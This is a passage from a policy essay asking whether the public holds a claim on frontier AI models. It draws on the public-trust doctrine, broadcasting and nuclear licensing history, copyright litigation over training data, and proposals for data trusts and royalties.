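He applies these parts to space mining. The framework is a guide to designing institutions, so it does not depend on a court finding that a trust already exists.

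For AI, the second part is the most useful because it requires governments to define "the public" before deciding what it is owed. They might name all of humanity as beneficiary of the digital commons, or only the people whose writing developers used. The other parts fit less well because companies made today's frontier models and keep them on servers in countries whose governments already have power over them, whereas nobody made the moon and no country may claim it.

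The history of space law is also discouraging for an international trust. No spacefaring nation has joined the 1979 agreement that declares the moon the common heritage of mankind, and in 2015 the United States recognised its companies' ownership of whatever they extract from celestial bodies. Countries with leading AI developers would have a similar reason to stay out of such a trust, and without them it would hold very little.

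### Could a statute create the trust?

A private trust, which a person creates by giving property to a trustee, is an alternative to the public doctrine, but Marinotti argues in *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts* that American trust law does not allow general data trusts either. A trust needs property, and neither courts nor scholars have settled which kinds of data qualify. "Data" can mean personal information, a digital file, a trade secret or something an AI produced, and he thinks each needs different rules.

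Weights may be an easier case than most, because they sit in an identifiable file. But this helps only a developer who wants to put its own weights in trust, because the public can't create a private trust over a file it doesn't own.

A statute could avoid the problem, subject to constitutional limits, by declaring certain weights trust property and naming a trustee. Huq's trust would begin this way. But Marinotti points out that if a data trust needs new legislation, lawmakers should compare it with the other schemes they could enact. The doctrine's long history gives them a model, but it doesn't show that a trust would be better than an ordinary licence.

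A statutory trust would also be weaker than the old doctrine. The harbour decision restrained the legislature itself, on the ground that one legislature may not give away the discretion of the next. By the same reasoning, lawmakers who created an AI trust could not stop their successors from abolishing it, unless they put it in a constitution. Courts might also enforce it less strictly. In a dispute Huq describes over building Barack Obama's presidential library on Chicago parkland, a federal trial court explained that Illinois judges closely examine grants of land that was once under water. When a statute has created a trust over land that was never under water, they ask only whether a later law is broad and definite enough to allow the new use.

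Yet a statute would answer the long-standing complaint that unelected judges use the doctrine to overrule elected lawmakers. Huq's reply to that complaint is that a democracy doesn't need every part to answer directly to voters, and that nobody wants politicians to have complete control of the police or elections. His reply is easier to accept when elected lawmakers created the trust than when judges invented one for a new technology.

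### Who would be the trustee?

In all of these cases the trustee was the state. The railroad and Los Angeles used the resource with the state's permission, and the trust limited what the state could let them do. In Huq's proposal, too, the trustee is a public official, and the companies only have custody of the data. The claim that a *developer* is a trustee needs a further argument that the doctrine does not supply.

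A statute could place a public-trust duty on the developer, as a broadcaster's public trustee licence does. But a trustee in the full legal sense must put the beneficiaries first and may profit only as the terms of the trust allow. A company that raised billions from investors could hardly accept that duty without changing what it owes its shareholders. A licence is easier to accept because the company may pursue its own profit as long as it meets the conditions.

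Calling the state the trustee and the developer its licensee would be closer to the doctrine and would give citizens more protection against their own government. State courts have let residents sue to enforce a public trust even when they had no special stake in the resource, although federal courts are stricter about who may sue. If the state is the trustee, residents can argue that it licensed a model on terms that were too generous, whereas if the developer is the trustee, they can complain only about the company and not about the officials who agreed to the terms.

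## What happened when broadcasting and nuclear power were licensed on public terms?

American broadcasters have not legally owned the frequencies they use since at least 1927, but they have rarely lost their licences. Nuclear power began as a government monopoly and later moved into private ownership, but reactor owners still need a licence. Both histories are relevant to the public-trust argument, because broadcasters accepted duties as trustees for the public, and taxpayers paid to invent nuclear technology.

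### Why Congress kept control of the airwaves

Two nearby radio stations on the same frequency drown each other out. A 1912 law made a cabinet secretary responsible for licensing stations, but courts ruled that he could not limit their power or hours. Many stations then changed frequency and raised their power as they liked. GAO's *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the result as "bedlam on the airwaves".

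In 1926 an Illinois court protected the Chicago Tribune's station from a newer rival because the Tribune had used the frequency first. If other courts had done the same, broadcasters might have come to own frequencies through use, much as Locke thought farmers came to own land.

Congress's *Radio Act of 1927* allowed companies the use of radio channels for limited periods, "but not the ownership thereof". According to GAO, applicants also had to waive any claim based on earlier use. The Communications Act of 1934 kept most of these rules and created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to apply them. The U.S. Code section *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* still provides that a licence creates no right beyond its "terms, conditions, and periods".

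The U.S. Code's *Application for license* requires the FCC to grant a licence if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase Congress left undefined. Members of the public with a sufficient interest can ask the FCC to refuse an application, and the FCC must hold a hearing if they raise a serious factual dispute.

In *Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n v. Sanders Bros. Radio Station* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a broadcasting licence gives its holder nothing "in the nature of a property right". A later court qualified this, saying that the Communications Act seems to create something close to a property interest for as long as the licence lasts. The rule applied only to the frequency, since the broadcaster owned its studio and transmitter outright and could sell them if it went off the air.

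### *Red Lion* and the broadcaster as trustee

In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to give it to him. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so the government may require those who get a licence to act partly on behalf of those who don't. It held that the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount". The station's side argued that frequencies were no longer scarce, but the Court found that nobody had proved this.

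Broadcasters were licensed as "public trustees", but they did not have to give airtime to everyone who asked. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Democratic National Committee, which wanted broadcasters to sell it time for political messages. Licensees had wide discretion over how to meet their duties. An AI developer with similar duties could likewise refuse many customers unless the law specifically guaranteed them access.

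The reasoning in *Red Lion* also differs from the public-trust argument for AI. The Supreme Court based the broadcaster's duty on the scarcity of spectrum and on the government's choice of who could broadcast. Nobody had made the spectrum, so the duty did not depend on who created it.

### Coase's objection to the scarcity argument

The economist Ronald Coase attacked the scarcity argument in "The Federal Communications Commission" (1959). He pointed out that almost everything people want is scarce, including land and labour, yet governments usually let people buy and sell land rather than choose the farmers who would best serve the public. Coase blamed the chaos of the 1920s on the lack of property rights in frequencies. If the government defined those rights and let stations trade them, a broadcaster that wanted a clearer signal could pay a neighbouring station to reduce its power.

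Congress partly took this advice in 1993, when it authorised the FCC to auction licences. One aim listed in the U.S. Code is to recover for the public "a portion of the value of the public spectrum resource". Winning bidders do not own the spectrum, and the FCC can still reclaim their licences. Paying at auction gives them no greater expectation of renewal than other licensees have. Congress also exempted existing television stations from bidding for their first digital licences.

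Coase's argument is strong against inferring a public trust from scarcity alone. Developers compete for a limited supply of advanced chips, for example, but they can buy them in a market, and the shortage does not show that they hold their models in trust for the public. His argument is much weaker against safety licensing. A market can allocate frequencies because the people affected can bargain, but the potential victims of a dangerous model cannot all bargain with its developer.

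### How broadcasters lost their licences

In the late 1970s the FCC reviewed about 3,000 applications a year to renew broadcast licences. Supporters of longer licence terms told GAO that broadcasters had faced minimal risk of losing a licence. Three of the best-known cases show what it took for a broadcaster to lose its licence.

John Brinkley, who became rich by transplanting goat glands into men, owned the radio station KFKB in Kansas. On the air he read letters from sick people he had never examined and prescribed medicines by number. Pharmacists who sold the medicines paid him a share. The FCC's predecessor refused to renew his licence in 1930. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal the next year and held that judging a station by its past programmes was not censorship (decision reprinted in Kahn, *Documents of American Broadcasting*, 1973). Brinkley then opened a more powerful station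 just across the Mexican border and continued to broadcast to Americans.

The owner of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, kept its licence for years despite strong evidence against it. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and two individuals asked the FCC not to renew the licence, complaining that the station promoted segregation, refused airtime to opponents and would not let Black people use its facilities, according to *Agencies of Regulation* (1978), a chapter in a broadcasting textbook. The FCC replied that they had no standing to take part in the renewal proceedings and renewed the licence for a year. The appeals court in Washington ruled in 1966 that representatives of the audience could take part, and in 1969 it cancelled a further renewal. A non-profit group kept the station on air from 1971 while the FCC looked for a permanent licensee.

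In 1980 the FCC voted to deny RKO General, a subsidiary of a tyre company, licences for its television stations in Boston, New York and Los Angeles, partly because of its parent company's misconduct, which included improper payments abroad. The appeals court upheld only the Boston decision, because it found that RKO had been dishonest with the FCC. RKO left the air in Boston in 1982, after a dispute of more than a decade. That year Congress saved RKO's New York station by guaranteeing a licence to any station that moved to a state without one of its kind, and RKO moved the station to New Jersey. In 1987 an FCC judge found the company unfit to hold its remaining licences, but it was able to sell the stations.

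These cases make revocation look slow and uneven. The FCC's predecessor refused to renew KFKB's licence within a few years of the 1927 Act, but the FCC defended WLBT's licence until a court stopped it, and RKO could sell stations that it might otherwise have lost. The threat of a hearing may still have led some broadcasters to behave better, which these cases wouldn't show.

### Renewal becomes the rule

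Congress limited the length of licences so that broadcasters would not acquire a lasting right to a frequency, but the terms grew longer. The first licences lasted six months, and by 1946 a licence could last three years (American Historical Association, *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?*, 1946). Congress extended the maximum to five years for television and seven for radio in 1981, then to eight for both in 1996, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*.

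Judges worried about the money that broadcasters had invested. In an opinion that the broadcasters' trade association reprinted for its members (NAB, 1946), one appeals court accepted that a station had no vested right to renewal, but called refusal a "drastic step" that the FCC could take only if the public interest required it. Buyers paid far more for stations than the equipment was worth because they were confident the FCC would renew the licences. In 1982 the appeals court in Washington accepted that a broadcaster with a good record could have a "renewal expectancy", which counted in its favour against a rival who wanted the same frequency.

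The Telecommunications Act of 1996 turned this expectation into something close to a right. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no wider pattern of abuse. It may not consider whether another applicant would do better. Before the Act, a rival could apply for a station's frequency when the licence expired and argue that it would serve the public better, but now it must wait until the FCC has rejected the incumbent.

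Short licence terms don't seem to have deterred many investors. When GAO surveyed 527 station managers about the three-year limit on licences, 77 percent were dissatisfied with it, but only about 17 percent reported serious harm to their ability to raise money. Lenders may not have worried because they did not expect the FCC to refuse a renewal. The survey therefore does not show how investors would react if an AI developer faced a real chance of losing its licence every three years.

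GAO recommended abolishing fixed licence terms. Under its plan, the FCC would have audited randomly chosen stations, and anyone could have asked the FCC at any time to revoke a licence. The broadcaster would normally have had to prove that it deserved to keep the licence. Congress did not adopt the plan, which would have replaced thousands of routine renewals with fewer, more serious reviews.

### Political pressure on ABC

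In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised the comedian Jimmy Kimmel for his remarks about the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Carr said on a podcast that companies could change their conduct "the easy way or the hard way", according to KIOS's *FCC orders early license renewal for ABC stations* (2026). Disney, which owns Kimmel's network, ABC, took his show off the air for six days.

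On April 28, 2026, the day after President Trump called for Kimmel's dismissal over a joke about the first lady, the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within thirty days. None of their licences would expire before 2028. In its lawsuit, ABC (2026) pointed out that until that week the FCC had not demanded an early renewal for more than half a century. The FCC denied punishing the network for speech and said it was investigating employment discrimination.

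The stations were in no immediate danger of going off the air. The U.S. Code keeps a licence in force until the FCC and the courts have finished with a renewal application. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner who opposed the order, said that revoking a licence could take years (Gomez (2026), in *FCC's Egregious Assault on the First Amendment Will Fail*). The U.S. Code also forbids the FCC to grant a renewal more than thirty days before a licence expires. On its face, this rule meant the FCC could examine the stations in 2026 but could not renew their licences until 2028.

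ABC told the court that it had already adjusted bookings of political guests on *The View* and put a candidate's interview with Kimmel on YouTube instead of television, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'* (2026). TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) reports that Verizon, Paramount and several other companies agreed to abandon their diversity programmes to get the FCC's approval for mergers.

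On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the early review. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses* reported her findings that ABC would probably prove retaliation and that the possible loss of its licences was serious enough to frighten "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". She counted at least eleven times that Trump had publicly urged the FCC to revoke the licences. But she refused a broader order against informal threats, and her decision is not a final judgment. TV Tech's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review* reported Carr as saying the FCC would appeal and was moving against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts".

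The ABC case suggests that the licensing power can do harm despite the long record of routine renewals, since ABC changed its programmes even though the FCC had revoked nothing. A vague public-interest duty makes this kind of pressure easier because almost any programme can be said to breach it.

### Nuclear power from state ownership to private licence

The United States spent about $2 billion of public money on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also owned nearly all the plants that produced this material. Congress did this mainly for military reasons, to keep the bomb and its ingredients under government control.

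The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to them. Senators who preferred public power called the bill a giveaway of something taxpayers had already paid for. Congress partly met their concern by allowing the Atomic Energy Commission, for some years, to require the owner of an important nuclear patent to license it to others, so that firms with early government contracts could not monopolise the industry.

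Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964, and the government phased out leasing it over the following decade. The 1964 law also let lenders, with the Commission's consent, take a claim over the fuel as well as the reactor, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Companies could now own everything in a nuclear plant, but they still needed permission to build and run it.

The Commission could revoke that permission if a company lied in its application, broke the terms of its licence or violated safety rules. It could also do so if it learned something that would have led it to refuse the original application. It could then immediately take back all the nuclear material the company held. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health, it could take the material or enter and run the plant before the usual hearings. The U.S. Code's *Revocation of licenses*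 requires just compensation for the use of the plant but does not mention payment for the fuel, which the government still owned when Congress wrote the rule in 1954.

Congress has only renumbered that section since, so the government kept its power to take the fuel back after it allowed companies to own it. A legislature that wanted a similar power over AI systems would not have to claim the state had owned them first, though it might have to pay for what it took.

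If a plant's owner has lost its licence but the public needs the plant to keep running, the U.S. Code's *Continued operation of facilities* lets the Commission have someone operate it until a new licence takes effect. The Commission must first consult the relevant regulator, and it must pay the owner just compensation for the plant's use. The owner loses control of the plant, but the section does not transfer title to the state.

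The government appears never to have used this power on a commercial power plant, so nobody knows how well it would work. Regulators have preferred to close unsafe plants temporarily. In 1987 they shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and they let it restart two years later under the same owner.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest, because it was supposed both to promote nuclear power and to make it safe. Congress split these jobs in 1974 and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI licensing authority that was also responsible for winning a technological race would have the same conflict.

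### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Broadcasting | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Nearby stations cannot share a frequency | Not the main reason for licensing | Chips can run short, but one model does not stop another from running |
| Public origin | Nobody made the spectrum | Government funded the invention and owned the first fuel | Developers use public text and research but pay for most of the training |
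| Harm | Interference and poor or one-sided programmes | Radiation and material for bombs | Misuse and loss of control, with the likelihood in dispute |
| Number of licensees | 9,449 stations in 1979 | Fewer than 100 operating power reactors | Probably a handful of developers |
| Ease of copying | A second signal on the same frequency spoils both | Very hard to copy a reactor or its fuel | Very easy to copy the weights |

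Broadcasting looks like the better precedent for a public trust, but an AI model is more like a broadcaster's transmitter than its frequency. Broadcasters built or bought their transmitters, and Congress never treated the equipment as public property. Congress put conditions on the use of frequencies, which broadcasters could not have used exclusively without the government's help. A developer with its own chips needs no comparable public channel to run a model. Supporters of the public-trust argument would have to show that training data plays the role of the frequency, but a developer that uses a web page does not stop anyone else from reading it.

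Nuclear power has stronger public origins than broadcasting, but it supports the public-trust argument less than those origins suggest. Congress knew that taxpayers had paid for the technology and still let companies own reactors and, later, fuel. It kept licensing because the plants were dangerous. This is good evidence that safety licensing can work alongside private ownership, and that public funding does not by itself prevent such ownership.

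Congress also acted early in both cases. It ruled out private ownership of frequencies before many broadcasters could establish a legal claim, and it made nuclear fuel government property before private companies had an industry to protect. AI developers already control their weights and have raised enormous sums on the expectation of keeping them, so a law making those weights public property now would disrupt far more than the 1927 Act did.

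Because there are few AI developers, they would be easier to supervise than thousands of radio stations but harder to replace. When a broadcaster lost a frequency, other companies usually wanted it. If hospitals and businesses depended on one developer's model, shutting it down could hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A regulator could instead remove the company and keep the service, following the precedents of WLBT's temporary operator and the nuclear provision for continued operation. This would be difficult with a frontier model, because the new operator would need the developer's computers and probably many of its staff.

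Taking back nuclear material works because a fuel rod can be in only one place. A regulator that seized a copy of a model's weights could not be sure there were no others. Brinkley had to build a new transmitter to escape American regulators, but a developer or thief could send weights to another country over the internet.

The ABC dispute is particularly relevant to language models, which answer questions about politicians every day. A licence that required a developer to serve the public interest would give officials a way to punish answers they disliked. Specific safety conditions, like those for reactors, should reduce this risk but would not remove it. The FCC cited a specific rule against employment discrimination as its reason for reviewing ABC, and the judge still found that retaliation was probably the real motive.

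## Does training on public data give the public a claim on the models?

Training on public data gives many authors a plausible claim to payment, but it gives the public as a whole only a weak claim on the models, because most of the data called public belongs to particular authors and publishers. The best arguments for a wider claim depend on the harm that models may do to the digital commons, and they are better arguments for charging developers for that harm than for holding models in trust.

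### What developers train on

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so the clearest figures come from a lawsuit by thirteen authors and describe old models. According to the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), about two-thirds of the data for Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, both released in 2023, came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. The rest came from Wikipedia, the code-hosting site GitHub, an archive of scientific papers, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and two collections of books.

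Meta wanted more books because they are long, consistent and usually well written. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but individual authors generally held the rights and no organisation could license them together. Meta then downloaded the books from pirate libraries. Anthropic saved more than seven million pirated books, according to The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. It also bought printed books in bulk and scanned them, according to the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

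Developers add other kinds of data later in training. They pay people to write example answers or to rank a model's answers, which is called human feedback. They also use text that an existing model generates, called synthetic data. Some have private data that outsiders cannot copy, such as Google's records of searches and emails.

Outsiders generally can't tell how much of each kind of data went into a current frontier model. The European Publishers Council, a trade group, complained in November 2026 that publishers don't have the information to tell whether developers have used their journalism (GreatReporter, *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense*, 2026).

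### Three meanings of "public"

People who say that models are trained on public data may mean that anyone can access the data, that anyone may reuse it, or that the public owns it. Often only one or two of these are true of a given dataset.

| Source | Can anyone reach it? | May anyone reuse it? | Who owns it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most web pages | Yes | Only if an exception to copyright applies | The author or publisher |
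| Wikipedia | Yes | Yes, on the terms of its open licence | Its contributors |
| Books out of copyright | Usually | Yes | Nobody |
| Pirated novels | Yes, unlawfully | Only if an exception to copyright applies | The author or publisher |
| Contractors' answers | No | No | Usually the company that paid for them |

Most web text is public only in the sense that anyone can access it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) says that the vast majority of Common Crawl carries no licence, so the people who wrote the text keep all their rights by default. A developer that used only openly licensed pages would have a small fraction of the collection.

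Books whose copyright has expired don't help the public-trust argument much either. Nobody owns them, so a developer can train on Dickens without permission, just as a theatre can stage his work without it. If a government did own some data, it could set terms for using it as any owner could, without a public trust.

### Copyright law in late 2026

American law lets people copy a work without permission when the copying is fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two judges in the same California court ruled two days apart, for different reasons, that developers' use of books in training was fair use.

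The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors had sued Anthropic. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put the books to a very different use (Sookman, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, 2025). He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026 (Associated Press, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026). The settlement doesn't set a price for training, because it covers past copying of listed books and leaves open claims about what Anthropic's models produce (National Law Review, *AI vs. Authors Update*, 2026).

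In the case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can produce endless new ones, which could ruin the market for the originals. But the thirteen authors who sued presented no evidence of this harm to their own books, so Meta won. Chhabria added that a developer that loses such a case will usually have to pay for a licence rather than stop. The authors must wait to appeal (Weld 2026, *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'*).

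The first federal appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer on September 29, 2026. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search tool using summaries written by editors at Westlaw, a rival service. The court found that the tool did much the same job as Westlaw and threatened both Westlaw's business and a growing market for licensing training data. But ROSS's tool only retrieved passages from existing judgments, and the court distinguished it from AI that writes new text (Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*).

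Judge Alsup had held that authors have no right to the market for training licences, and Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds his decision hard to reconcile with the appeals court's. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), no appeals court had settled the question for language models by November 2026, and a large group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending.

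EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, wrote that the exception covers training in principle if the developer had lawful access and the copyright owner had not opted out (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026). He thought a chatbot's answers could infringe a news publisher's rights if they reused an article's wording so fully that nobody needed to read the original (Society for Computers and Law, *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*). His opinion does not bind the court.

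A Munich court has been much stricter, holding in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the weights therefore contained unlawful copies (Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*). OpenAI has appealed (Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music firm*). In a later case about six songs, the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno and applied American law to training in the United States (The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*). A British court had disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data (The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026)).

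If higher courts accept the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter might be able to stop a developer from running a model that contains her song. That is about as close as copyright comes to giving anyone a claim on a model, and the claim would belong to the songwriter rather than the public.

Copyright gives the public no claim on the models, because each copyright belongs to the author of a particular work or to whoever acquired it from her. A developer owes the copyright owner money if training infringes the copyright, and owes nothing if training is fair use. Copyright also doesn't cover facts or ideas, so the accumulated knowledge that AI Commons appeals to is largely free for everyone to use, including developers.

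### A public trust for training data

Chan and his co-authors propose giving the public a claim that copyright does not provide. Their national data trust would hold the text, images and feedback that developers train on, whereas Huq's trust covers personal data. A board would manage the data for the public, report to the legislature and have some of the independence of a central bank. This independence would matter because a government could otherwise press the board to remove embarrassing facts from the data.

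The trust would copy the web continually, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, and document what it collected. It would ask users of sites that forbid copying to opt in. It could invite people to transfer their private data from companies such as Google and Meta, or a law could require the transfer. It would also seek human feedback from the people whom developers pay to provide it.

The trust would license its data to commercial developers in return for a percentage of the revenue from their models. *Reclaiming the digital commons* (Chan and Bradley, 2023), a shorter version of the proposal, suggests spending the money on grants for artists and a "Digital Commons Dividend" for the public. The trust would own only data, but it could also demand audits or limits on how fast customers can generate text, which would give it some control over how developers used their models.

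The trust would have to check that developers trained only on its data. It could hide unusual pairs of phrases in the data, so that a model trained on them would respond to one phrase with the other. A developer that also used its own data would still pass this test, so the trust would ask for copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, with a record of the data used between them. It would confirm that the weights in the first copy were random, then repeat a few stretches of training and compare the results. Repeating all of the training would be very expensive, and Chan and colleagues knew of no way to choose stretches that was guaranteed to detect cheating.

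The developer might still sell a different model. A cloud company could prevent this by checking the file against a digital fingerprint of the approved weights before running it. Chan and colleagues admit that the trust could do little if the developer used its own computers and nobody else had the weights.

Developers might join the trust voluntarily to get well-documented data and reduce their legal risk, or to earn a label like the Fair Trade mark on coffee. Otherwise, the law could require anyone training a commercial model on scraped data to get the trust's authorisation first, which would in effect be a conditional licence.

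The compulsory version seems necessary, because developers have little reason to pay for web pages they can download themselves, and established developers have already copied much of the web. If the trust licensed pages whose authors had reserved their rights, those authors could complain that the state was selling their work. The European Publishers Council wants publishers to negotiate voluntary licences and keep control of their own articles.

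### From contribution to claim

A data trust could enforce the public's claim, but its supporters still have to show that the claim exists. That is hard, although RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of ownership, reports in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) that participants in one of its discussions agreed that the hard part was institutional design rather than justification.

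Chan and colleagues argue that models can damage the commons indirectly, although copying a web page uses nothing up and it's unclear what its author has lost. If programmers ask a chatbot instead of visiting Stack Exchange, the site loses advertising income and perhaps the volunteers who answer questions. Because models make text easy to produce, good contributions can also become harder to find. Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that news sites have already lost traffic as chatbot summaries replace search results that link to them.

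This reply is most convincing for news, because reporters have to be paid. It justifies making developers support the commons, through a levy for example. Canada has charged a levy on blank cassettes and CDs and passed the money to musicians, but the levy never gave musicians a share in the companies that made the cassettes and CDs.

The two California judges disagreed about whether training resembles human learning. Alsup compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time. He was right that scale affects the harm, but it doesn't create a debt for what was learned. A novelist owes her library nothing, however well her book sells. Chhabria's argument is about what other writers may lose, and it would be just as strong if the model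 hadn't been trained on their work.

Another difficulty is that each contribution is tiny. If one person withheld her writing, the model would be practically unchanged, which could suggest that she is owed practically nothing. But if everyone withheld their writing, the model could not exist in anything like its present form. Taxpayers similarly pay for a bridge together, even though no single taxpayer's money determines whether it gets built. The model's dependence on everyone's combined writing is the best reason to think that contributors have a claim as a group, even if their individual claims are worth very little.

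The people who contributed training data don't match the public of any one country. A national trust that paid an equal dividend to Americans would pay an American who has never posted anything online and contributed nothing, but not a Brazilian who has blogged for twenty years and contributed a lot. RadicalxChange bases society's broader claim partly on the fact that everyone bears the risks of AI without sharing the gains. That would be true even of a model trained without any public data, so it doesn't support a claim based on contributing data.

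The argument may also apply too widely. Search engines copy the web, dictionary publishers depend on how millions of people speak, and engineering firms use mathematics they didn't invent. If using what others had made were enough, the public would have a claim on nearly every business. Chan and Bradley would exempt search engines that send users to the original pages, which suggests that a developer should owe something only when its product replaces the work it was built from. This limit is sensible, but it would leave out many uses of the same model. A chatbot competes with newspapers when it summarises the morning's news, but when it suggests a new antibiotic, it does not obviously compete with the chemists whose papers it learned from.

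Chan and Bradley also compare their plan to the land tax of Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist. George argued that the community creates the value of land, since a plot in a growing city becomes more valuable even if its owner does nothing. Much of the value of training data similarly comes from the whole collection. But George wanted to tax the land and leave the buildings to their builders. By the same reasoning, the public could charge developers for using the commons, but developers would keep the models they built from it.

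### If developers buy or generate their data

A developer can weaken the contributors' claim by paying for its data. A newspaper that sells its archive has agreed to the use and been paid for it. The case is less clear when a social network sells posts its users wrote for free.

Chan and Bradley would have their trust cover data from paid contractors too. They give the example of programmers whom OpenAI hired to write code for training, and worry that the resulting model will put other programmers out of work. That risk may be a good reason to help programmers, but it has little to do with contribution, because OpenAI paid for the data and many of those who lose their jobs will have supplied none of it.

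Synthetic data raise a harder problem, because the model that generated them may have been trained on the web. If that model's developer owes something to the people who wrote the web, a developer who trains a new model on its output arguably does too. But if the obligation passed on indefinitely, a student would also owe something to the people who wrote the library books their teacher learned from. The claim probably weakens as developers add more work and data of their own, although nobody has a principled way to say how fast.

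Synthetic data would also reduce the trust's bargaining power. Chan and colleagues foresaw this in 2023 and recommended setting up the trust before developers no longer needed human writing. After that point, the public's claim might be just as valid, but the trust could no longer enforce it by threatening to withhold data. A legal requirement to license the model itself would not have this weakness.

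### What a royalty would pay

A 2021 internal Anthropic memo, made public during the Bartz case, proposed giving data producers a share of the profits from the models they helped train. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, took the proposal seriously. RadicalxChange says no AI company has adopted such a scheme, and argues that none can afford to while its competitors train on data without paying for it.

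As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year and pays authors a 5% royalty, or $3 billion. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, and every token earns the same, someone who wrote one million of those tokens would get $200 a year.

A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight novels. A novelist would earn about $27 a year per book, and someone who had written 10,000 words of advice on a forum would earn less than $3 a year. Anthropic paid about $3,000 per book in its settlement, which is more than a century of these royalties, but that was a one-time payment for piracy.

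Equal payment per token is unrealistic, since Meta's staff thought books were far more useful than ordinary web pages. RadicalxChange describes a proposal by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez to divide the money according to each source's share of the developer's training mix. They would estimate the total value of the data from measurements of how a model's performance changes with the amount of data. Their method would pay novelists more per token than writers of junk pages. Most people's payments would still not be large, because a million tokens would earn an average of only $4,000 even if the developer handed over its entire revenue.

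Divided equally among Americans, the same $3 billion would give each person less than $10. In a single fund, it could pay 30,000 writers and editors $100,000 each to maintain the parts of the commons that models are weakening. So if the aim is to preserve the commons, grants make more sense than a dividend.

Paying contributors would give them no control over the models. If a writer withdrew a million tokens of her work, she would remove one part in 15 million of the data, and the developer would hardly notice. A large group could demand better terms, and it need not be a public body. GEMA, the organisation that won the Munich cases, represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers. RadicalxChange wants Congress to exempt similar groups from antitrust law so that American authors can bargain together.

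A group representing people whose writing was used in training would probably bargain for higher fees, because its members want them. It would have little reason to insist on safety tests or on cheap access for people who had written nothing. A public trust could insist on both, but its authority to do so would come more from the legislature than from anyone's contribution. If the trust later stopped supplying data, the developer could keep running the model it had already trained, unless a contract or statute prevented it.

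## Does publicly funded research give the public a claim on the models?

Governments paid for much of the early research behind frontier AI, while companies paid for most of the work that turned it into products. The public money gives taxpayers only a weak claim on today's models, because governments usually let anyone use the results. Governments have a stronger case for attaching conditions to the help they give developers now.

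### Who paid for the ingredients

The Public AI Network (2024), which wants governments to build AI as public infrastructure, argues that the algorithms behind powerful AI came from decades of public research. This is largely right for the early decades. In the late 1950s the US Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many small units). In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of backpropagation, the method developers still use to work out how to adjust each connection during training. In the paper, they thank the same naval office and a private foundation for financial support.

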